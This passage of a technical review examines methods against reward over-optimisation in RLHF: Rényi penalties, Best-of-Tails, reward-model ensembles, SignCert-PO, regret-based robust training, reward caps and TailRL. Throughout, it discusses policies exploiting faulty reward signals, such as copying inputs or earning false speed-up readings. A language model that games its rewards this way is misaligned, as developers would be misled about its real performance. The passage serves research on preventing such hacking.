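For best-of-n, Zhang and colleagues show that the Rényi divergence is at most $\log n$, so the proxy reward grows no faster than about $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. They conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. But slow growth does not change which response ranks first, and when errors are independent and heavy-tailed, true utility can still return to the base model's average.

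### Tests with heavier tails

Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps. A 0.5-billion-parameter reward model supplied the proxy scores, used either unchanged or after the power transform described earlier (powers 6, 8 and 10). A separate 1.7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "gold" scores on 128 held-out prompts. They compared the KL penalty with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, always at $\beta = 1$.

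The gold score rose and then collapsed with KL and the higher powers, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. The gold score typically rose and levelled off with the Rényi penalties.

A second experiment used the kind of meaningless text described earlier. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy sent its tokens directly to an 8-billion-parameter reward model, without the prompt, and could search for any sequence that scored well. The gold score was an older reward model's rating of the decoded text. This score eventually fell under KL but plateaued under orders 2 and 4.

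The comparison is not quite fair because $D_\alpha$ never decreases with $\alpha$, so a Rényi penalty with $\beta = 1$ is at least as strict as a KL penalty with the same $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ might also have prevented the collapse under KL, so a fair test would vary $\beta$ for both penalties.

The power transform is also an odd model of reward error, because it preserves the ranking of the responses and creates no new exploit. A reward based on each response's rank within its group would completely undo the transform. Scores of −0.5, 0.2, 1 and 2 become about 0, 0, 1 and 256 when raised to the eighth power. Standard GRPO normalisation then gives the first three responses almost the same advantage, about −0.58, so the policy no longer learns which of them is better. This loss of information may partly explain the collapse.

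The gold scores also have limits. Another reward model can share the proxy's errors, and in the second experiment the judge scored the text without the prompt, so its scores could not reflect whether the text answered the prompt. As a further check, the researchers added zero-mean Weibull noise to the reward. Training remained stable under the Rényi penalties, but there was no KL run for comparison.

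### Adjusting the penalty to each prompt

Best-of-Tails, the method of Hsu and colleagues, chooses among sampled responses and sets its caution separately for each prompt. It uses the Tsallis divergence, $(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[(\pi/\pi_0)^\alpha] - 1)/(\alpha - 1)$, which equals the chi-squared divergence at $\alpha = 2$ and approaches KL as $\alpha$ falls to 1. The method draws $N$ responses, scales their rewards to between 0 and 1, and selects one at random with weights

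$$w = \left(1 + \frac{(\alpha-1)\,U}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ favours high scores more strongly. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a response that scores 1 is 148 times as likely as one that scores 0.5 when $\alpha$ is near 1. The factor is 2.9 at $\alpha = 1.5$ and 1.8 at $\alpha = 2$.

The method sets $\alpha = 1 + \hat\kappa/(\hat\kappa + \kappa_0)$, where $\hat\kappa$ is a Hill estimate from the top $\sqrt N$ scores and $\kappa_0$ is its median across prompts. It is therefore most conservative on prompts where many responses score close to the maximum.

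Their theoretical argument for this choice has a flaw. For large $\kappa$, it gives the reward error in their bound a coefficient of $1/(4\lambda^2\kappa)$ under exponential weights and $1/(4(\lambda+1)^2\kappa)$ under linear weights, but the calculation for exponential weights drops terms as large as the ones it keeps. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the coefficient for exponential weights should be about $1.1/\kappa$ instead of $25/\kappa$, compared with $0.2/\kappa$ for linear weights. Exponential weights also gain twice as much proxy reward. Ignoring sampling error, linear weights are therefore better only if the typical reward error exceeds about half the reward range.

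The experiments are more encouraging. Hsu and colleagues used three language models (2 to 7 billion parameters) and four reward models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with $N$ up to 1,024. Accuracy typically fell at large $N$ under best-of-n and exponential weights, and stopped improving early under linear weights. Best-of-Tails reached higher peaks than linear weights and avoided the decline. However, the main comparison includes no fixed $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, so the benefit might come from using an intermediate penalty rather than from adapting it.

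Like a robust mean, Best-of-Tails uses only the scores. It therefore applies the same degree of caution to two reward models that return the same scores, even if one is right and the other is wrong.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the five scores into one reward by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance.

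Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary that shifts weight towards the models with the lowest scores and pays a KL cost for doing so. For $k$ models with scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$, the resulting reward $\tilde r$ satisfies

$$e^{-\tilde r/\beta} = \frac{e^{-R_1/\beta} + \dots + e^{-R_k/\beta}}{k}.$$

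This reward approaches the mean for large $\beta$ and the minimum as $\beta$ falls to zero. If the scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it equals $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$.

Suppose an exploit deserves a score of 1, but some of five models give it 10.

| Rule | One model wrong | Four models wrong | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.8 | 8.2 | 10 |
| Median | 1 | 10 | 10 |
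| Minimum | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −3.7 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Adversary formula, $\beta = 1$ | 1.2 | 2.6 | 10 |

The median fails once most of the models are wrong, whereas the minimum needs only one accurate model. The variance penalty can push the reward below every individual score. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the models could justify such a reward. They also warn that the exponential formula is unstable if the models' scores have heavy tails, and suggest using low quantiles instead.

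Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models, using a larger "gold" reward model as the judge. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, they found no over-optimisation when they used the ensemble's minimum reward or penalised its variance. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over single reward models, or 75% when a quarter of the comparison labels were wrong. PPO still needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation, but a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which clearly lowered the gold score.

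The last column of the table remains a problem because models trained on the same data can share an error. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) concludes that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. On a helpfulness task with the smallest reward models, lowering the KL weight from 0.05 to 0.025 cut average reward from 1.50 to 0.04 when the ensemble used the mean, and from 1.45 to 0.15 when it used the median. Subtracting the standard deviation helped only slightly, as average reward still fell from 1.59 to 0.24.

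*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) maximises a weighted mix of ordinary and worst-case performance. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the reward. The estimate is small for the policy's typical responses and large for atypical ones, so it could penalise an exploit even when all reward models agree on its score, if the exploit is unusual enough. However, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that conservative training on a fixed dataset can amplify reward hacking when the model later trains on its own responses.

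### Doubtful advantage signs

A single reward model also contains information about how reliable its scores are. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask how much the reward model would have to change before a response's advantage switched sign. Most reward models compute a score as $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is a vector of internal features of the response. If $\bar h$ is the group's average feature vector, the smallest change in $w$ that flips the sign of the advantage $A_j$ has length

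$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}.$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. It chooses $\epsilon$ so that a fixed share of each batch (40% in one set of runs) has $\Delta_j < \epsilon$, and the update reverses direction for those responses.

This rule doesn't automatically treat extreme scores as doubtful. With Dr. GRPO advantages, $A_j = w \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$, so the size of the score cancels out and $\Delta_j$ depends only on the length of $w$ and the angle between $w$ and $h_j - \bar h$. The method discounts a response whose features are very unusual in ways that barely affect its score, but an exploit that scores 1,000 because its features lie far along $w$ keeps its influence. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that they target only sign errors, and that one large error can shift the group mean and flip the signs of other responses' advantages.

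They measured how often a gold model preferred each policy's answers to reference answers written by humans.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% |

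SignCert-PO was the best method in five of six settings and took no longer per step than Dr. GRPO. In the remaining setting, shown in the middle column, a method that discourages unfamiliar responses did best, at 78.3%. The ensemble used three smaller reward models to keep the total size similar, though using larger models did not improve its results with Pythia 1B. With a very weak KL penalty of 0.001, the gold score collapsed under both Dr. GRPO and SignCert-PO. The researchers used the gold model to choose the settings for every method, which developers without a gold model could not do.

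### Worst-case reward and worst-case regret

Distributionally robust training optimises the policy for the worst reward function in a set around the learned one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) lets an adversary change the rewards of all responses to a prompt by a total of $\delta$. The standard approach maximises the worst-case average reward, which equals the average proxy reward minus $\delta$ times the probability of the most likely response. Wang, Liu and Blanchet consider this too cautious because the penalty ignores which responses rank highest.

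They minimise worst-case *regret* instead, meaning the shortfall from the policy that would be best under the same altered rewards. In the optimal policy, every response except the top-scoring one has probability $(U_i - t)_+/\delta$ for some threshold $t$, and the top-scoring response gets the remaining probability. As $\delta$ grows, the threshold falls and more responses receive some probability. The practical algorithm adds a bonus to the GRPO rewards, which is largest for responses with a high score and a low probability under the current policy. In this algorithm, $\delta$ grows with the policy's KL divergence from the base policy.

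With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the regret method raised the gold score by 1.43 at its peak. The peak gains were 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for PPO, 0.94 and 1.00 for the two ensemble methods, and 0.79 for worst-case reward. These figures are averages over five runs. Scores from the gold model also helped determine $\delta$ and the other settings, and achieving the peak in practice would require knowing when to stop training.

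Wang and colleagues prove that the regret method does at least as well as maximising worst-case reward if the proxy ranks all responses correctly. An exploit breaks this assumption. In the four-response example, when the error on D is $\delta = 10$, the regret method gives D a probability of 90% and C 10%, so the average true utility is 0.3. Maximising worst-case reward splits the probability equally among B, C and D, which raises the average to 1.67. The bonus has a similar weakness, because it most favours responses such as an exploit that is still rare but scores very highly.

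The rule for increasing $\delta$ also depends on the tail of the error. It uses the same inequality that caps the mean of a light-tailed reward at a given KL divergence, but applies it to the size of the error. If the error is heavy-tailed, the inequality does not cap its mean size.

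## The bias that robustness introduces

A method that limits the effect of high scores does so even when the scores are correct. The resulting bias depends on how much of the average reward comes from rare, large values, and whether it does harm depends on how many of those values are correct.

### How much a cap removes

If a reward is never negative, its mean equals the area under its tail-probability curve:

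$$\mathbb{E}[U] = \int_0^\infty \Pr(U > \tau)\, d\tau.$$

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, use this identity to design a training method that emphasises rare high rewards. It also gives the bias of a capped mean. A cap at $c$ removes the area beyond $c$, so the *truncation bias* is

$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \mathbb{E}[\min(U, c)] = \int_c^\infty \Pr(U > \tau)\, d\tau.$$

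For a Pareto tail $x^{-\alpha}$ that starts at 1, the integral is $c^{1-\alpha}/(\alpha-1)$.

| Tail | Mean | Share of scores above 10 | Bias, cap at 10 | Bias, cap at 100 | Bias, cap at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^{-3}$ | 1.5 | 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.0000005 |
| $x^{-1.5}$ | 3 | 3.2% | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

A cap at 10 lowers the mean of the first distribution by 0.3% and that of the second by 21%. Reducing the second bias to 0.005 would require a cap of 160,000. Consistent estimators remove the bias by raising the threshold as the sample grows, but this also lets exploits affect the estimate again.

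A bias that is the same for every policy is harmless, because shifting every average by the same amount doesn't change which policy ranks highest. But when policies' reward distributions have different tails, the bias can differ between them and change the ranking.

### When a cap reverses a preference

Suppose two policies write programs and the reward is the speed-up. The steady policy always gets a speed-up of 2. The risky policy gets a speed-up of 1 in 99% of its responses and 200 in the other 1%.

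| Policy | Mean reward | Mean reward with a cap at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Risky | 2.99 | 1.09 |

The risky policy has the higher mean, but any cap below 101 makes the steady policy look better. If the scores of 200 are real, the cap favours the worse policy. If a faulty timer produced them and those programs actually run at the reference speed, the risky policy's true mean is 1, and the cap corrects the ranking.

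If a share $q$ of the 200s are real, the risky policy's true mean is $1 + 1.99q$. That policy is better when $q$ is above about 50%. The scores are identical for every value of $q$, so a developer can't use them to decide whether to use the cap.

The bias need not hurt performance in practice. The milestone rewards in *CUDA Agent* gave no extra credit for large speed-ups, yet training with them produced faster kernels than training with the raw speed-up ratio.

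### Rare successes that are real

The tail formula shows how a cap and the method of Ramasubramanian and colleagues, called TailRL, make opposite choices. Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability that a response scores above $\tau$. Ordinary training maximises the area under $p(\tau)$, so it gives equal weight to an increase in $p(\tau)$ at every threshold. A cap gives no weight to thresholds above $c$. TailRL maximises

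$$\int_0^1 \log p(\tau)\, d\tau$$

for rewards between 0 and 1, which gives each threshold the weight $1/p(\tau)$. A level that the policy reaches once in 1,000 responses then counts 1,000 times as much as one it always reaches. With $N$ sampled responses the weight is at most $N$, since a small sample contains little information about rarer events.

In training, TailRL gives each threshold one unit of credit and divides that credit equally among the sampled responses that score above the threshold. A response's weight is its total credit, and its advantage is that weight minus the group average. Suppose 12 of 16 rewritten programs fail, three copy the original and score 1, and one is four times faster. The table gives the advantages without dividing by the standard deviation.

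| Method | Failed programs | Copies | Faster program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean baseline | −0.44 | +0.56 | +3.56 |
| Mean baseline, rewards capped at 1 | −0.25 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| TailRL | −0.25 | 0 | +3.00 |

With the cap, the update reinforces copying as strongly as a real improvement. TailRL doesn't reinforce copying at all.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested this kind of problem with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model that rewrote slow C++ programs. Before training, 74.4% of its responses were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and only 2.1% were correct and faster. GRPO and RLOO (a similar method whose baseline is the average reward of the other responses) ended up copying the input. More than 98% of their programs were correct, but their mean reward settled just below 1. TailRL's mean reward reached 2.92, although fewer of its programs were correct. When the researchers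 drew 1,024 responses per problem and kept the fastest correct one, the average speed-up was 7.7 for TailRL, 0.98 for GRPO and 0.96 for RLOO.

Neither GRPO nor RLOO used a cap here, so ordinary training can lose rare successes even without one. A cap at 1 would have removed the remaining incentive to find them. In a separate maze task, TailRL's advantage was largest when the starting policy rarely found a shortest path, in some cases only once in 10,000 attempts. When the starting policy often found such paths, TailRL, GRPO and RLOO performed similarly.

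TailRL is safe only if its rewards are accurate. If the four-fold speed-up in the example were a false reading, the exploit would receive all of the positive advantage. The C++ experiment guarded against this by running every program on a test suite and timing it in a processor simulator, which removes random timing noise. TailRL's gradient is a sum of best-of-$k$ gradients over all $k$, weighted by $1/k$, so it trains the policy to do well when someone selects its highest-scoring responses. With heavy-tailed errors, those responses may be no better than average.

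Extreme losses can be real too. For Kwa and colleagues' stock-trading agent, clipping the reward hides both huge gains and huge losses. Suppose one strategy earns 1 on 99 days out of 100 and loses 200 on the remaining day, while a second earns 0.5 every day. If daily profits are clipped to between −1 and 1, the first strategy averages 0.98 a day and looks almost twice as good as the second, although it actually loses an average of 1.01 a day.

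### Medians of 0-or-1 rewards

A median baseline introduces a different distortion when rewards are 0 or 1. It gives zero advantage to all failures when most responses fail, and to all successes when most succeed. The table shows this for groups of nine, before any division by a scale.

| Correct responses | Mean baseline: correct | Mean baseline: wrong | Median baseline: correct | Median baseline: wrong |
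|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 9 | +0.78 | −0.22 | +1 | 0 |
| 7 of 9 | +0.22 | −0.78 | 0 | −1 |

With a mean baseline, correct and incorrect responses both contribute whenever a group contains both. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* shows that the average squared advantage with this baseline is $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the share of correct responses, so the signal is strongest at 50%. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the median baseline of Kim's MC-GRPO as switching abruptly from learning only from successes to learning only from failures as $\hat p$ rises past 50%.

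In large groups the switch does not bias the average direction of the update. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over all of a policy's responses, so raising the probability of successes and lowering that of failures have the same expected effect. The switch does add noise. If successes and failures have gradients of similar size, the formulas of Decugis and colleagues imply that using a baseline of 0 instead of the success rate $p$ multiplies the mean squared size of each response's contribution by $1/(1-p)$. The increase is 11% at a success rate of 10% and nearly 100% just below 50%.

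One-sided updates also change how varied the policy's output is. *Entropy* measures this variety, and it is high when the policy spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Decugis and colleagues rescaled the advantages of failed responses by different amounts while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Giving failures less weight made entropy collapse, and giving them more weight raised it. This is partly because lowering a sampled token's probability frees probability for all other tokens, including ones the policy never samples. The Adam optimiser enlarges these tiny changes. Decugis and colleagues recommend starting with balanced weights and adding weight to failures only if entropy collapses.

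However, *Quantile Advantage Estimation* uses one-sided updates deliberately. Its baseline is the $K$-quantile of the group's rewards, with $K = 0.4$ by default, so when a prompt's success rate is 60% or lower, the policy learns only from the successful responses. About 80% of responses had zero advantage. Replacing the mean with this quantile raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 39.7% to 48.2% on AIME 2024 and from 32.7% to 34.9% on AIME 2025. With another method of controlling entropy, accuracy on AIME 2024 was almost unchanged, at 44.7% compared with 44.9%.

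The two papers are compatible. In the runs with the larger gain, entropy had been growing too fast, mostly because of responses with negative advantages, and the quantile baseline removed many of those responses. This makes training more stable but has little to do with reward errors. If the only passing response to a hard problem is a false pass, a median baseline makes that response the only source of the prompt's update.

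### Blurred differences among the best responses

A cap gives all responses above it the same reward, and a sigmoid gives high-scoring responses nearly the same reward. Under PAR, for example, a response that scores 9 points above the reference gets barely more reward than one that scores 5 points above it. At $\beta = 0.1$, the KL-penalised optimum raises the probability of the better response relative to the other by only 7% from the base policy.

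Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that accuracy among the best responses matters most. Their theory assumes that the proxy reward is a function of true utility, $U = f(V)$, and that both are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the base policy. The divergence of the optimal policy then depends only on $\beta$, and its average true utility is

$$\int_0^1 w(u)\, f^{-1}(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\, dt}.$$

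Here $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true utility of a response with proxy reward $u$, and $w(u)$ is the weight it receives. The exponential factor puts most of the weight on high proxy rewards. At $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of proxy rewards has 63% of the weight and the top half has 99.3%.

The next table gives the formula's results for two kinds of misranking. It also shows the effect of a cap at the median score, which the theorem doesn't cover because the cap changes the distribution of rewards.

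| Proxy reward | Average true utility at $\beta = 0.1$ | Limit as $\beta$ goes to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 1 |
| Order reversed within the worst half | 0.90 | 1 |
| Order reversed within the best half | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Best half all equal, because of a cap | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Reversing the order of the worst half of responses barely lowers average utility, while reversing the best half eventually brings the policy back to the base average of 0.5. The cap's effect falls between these two. If the cap gives the top share $s$ of responses the same reward, average utility cannot exceed $1 - s/2$. A cap that affects only the top 1% therefore lowers average utility by at most 0.005 in this model, although the loss could be much larger if utility had a heavy upper tail.

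The same formula shows why a cap can help. The cases above only reorder responses within the better or worse half. If the worst responses instead had the highest proxy rewards, as exploits do, $f^{-1}(u)$ would be close to zero where the exponential factor is largest.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics, which are weighted lists of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and a smaller version of it checked each response against them. The reward was the weighted share of criteria the response met, so it could not exceed 1, and two very good responses could easily tie. To separate them, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 pairs of strong responses and asked it to add criteria that distinguished one from the other. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model with GRPO and compared its answers with those of the finished Qwen3-8B model.

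| Rubric | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Accuracy on stronger responses | Accuracy on weaker responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with one great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

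The accuracy columns show how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two responses was better. Ties counted as errors, so a figure below 50% does not mean the rubric ranked responses backwards. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early, then deteriorated, while the most refined rubrics delayed the decline.

The comparison between one good pair and one great pair supports the theory best. The great pair gave higher accuracy on strong responses and lower accuracy on weak ones, yet it produced a better policy. The last two rows fit the theory less well, because the diverse pairs produced better policies despite slightly lower accuracy on strong responses. GPT-4.1 deliberately served as both rubric writer and judge, so that the reward and the final evaluation would not apply different standards. Scores on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with criteria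 from experts, also rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones.

How much information saturation discards from a real reward model depends on whether its high scores contain any. In the PAR experiments, the reward model's preferences stopped tracking the judge's once a response scored about 1.4 points above the reference, so flattening the difference between leads of 5 and 9 points probably discarded very little.

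### Why scores alone are not enough

These costs would disappear if a rule could keep the true extremes and discard the false ones. The argument that no rule based only on scores can do this has three premises:

1. The rule's only input is the set of scores.
2. A real success and an exploit can have the same score, in groups whose other scores are also the same.
3. A rule gives the same output whenever its input is the same.

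The rule must therefore give both responses the same weight. If it reduces the exploit's influence to a tenth, it does the same to the real success. Randomising the rule doesn't help, since both responses would still have the same chance of receiving any given weight.

The second premise is more open to question, because it fails if developers know a limit on real scores, for instance if a reported speed-up is greater than the hardware could deliver. However, developers need knowledge about the hardware to set such a limit and can't infer it from the scores. The limit also misses every false score within the possible range, such as the 18-fold speed-up in CUDA-L1.

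One way around this problem is to collect more information about the highest-scoring responses, which can be practical because there are few of them. A batch of 1,000 prompts with 64 responses each contains about 64 responses in the top 0.1%. If reviewers check 30 of these at random and find no false scores, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of such scores are false. That would be enough to reject the cap in the two-policy example.

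The check must not share the reward's error. Measuring again with the same faulty timer, for example, would repeat the error. Similarly, the refined rubrics in *Chasing the Tail* add information about the best responses, but they are only a partial solution because they still rely on one model's judgment of quality.

A cap can also trigger such checks. Developers could at first give the capped reward to every response that scores above the cap, then restore the full reward if an independent check confirms the score. If the checks finish before the update, real successes would keep their full reward, and unverified responses would get no more than the cap.

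### Choosing a threshold

Lowering the cap lets through less false reward but removes more real reward. Suppose one response in 1,000 is an exploit with a true utility of 0 and a score above any cap under consideration, while the other responses have correct scores with a Pareto tail. With a cap of $c$, the exploits add $0.001c$ to the capped mean.

| Cap | Real reward lost, tail $x^{-3}$ | Real reward lost, tail $x^{-1.5}$ | False reward that remains |
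|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 1.41 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.06 | 1 |

The two errors have opposite signs, but a developer can't count on them to cancel while training changes the share of exploits. The cap that minimizes the sum of their sizes is 10 for the lighter tail and 100 for the heavier one. At each of these caps, honest scores above the cap are as common as exploits. Raising the cap slightly recovers real reward in proportion to the share of honest scores above it and admits false reward in proportion to the share of exploits, so the sum is smallest when the two shares are equal.

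Applying this rule requires knowing the share of responses that are exploits, which cannot be determined from the scores and also changes. If the share grows from 0.1% to 10%, the best cap for the lighter tail falls from 10 to about 2.2. If the cap stays at 10, the false reward rises from 0.01 to 1.

Setting the cap too high or too low can cause a problem that reinforces itself. If the cap is too high, each update makes the exploit more common. If it is too low, the policy may stop producing exceptional responses, and Ramasubramanian and colleagues point out that training can hardly recover a behaviour the policy no longer samples. They also note that a policy trained to pass one fixed threshold is not rewarded for improving beyond it, and can still perform poorly at higher thresholds.

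Published advice on tuning is sparse and mostly concerns other problems. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* suggests $K = 0.6$ when entropy is low and $K = 0.4$ when it is high. That may keep training stable, but entropy doesn't measure whether high scores are correct. A more relevant method is to check the quality of responses at several score levels and set the threshold where higher scores stop predicting higher quality. Developers would need to repeat the check during training, because a threshold that suits the base policy's responses may be far too high once exploits have spread.
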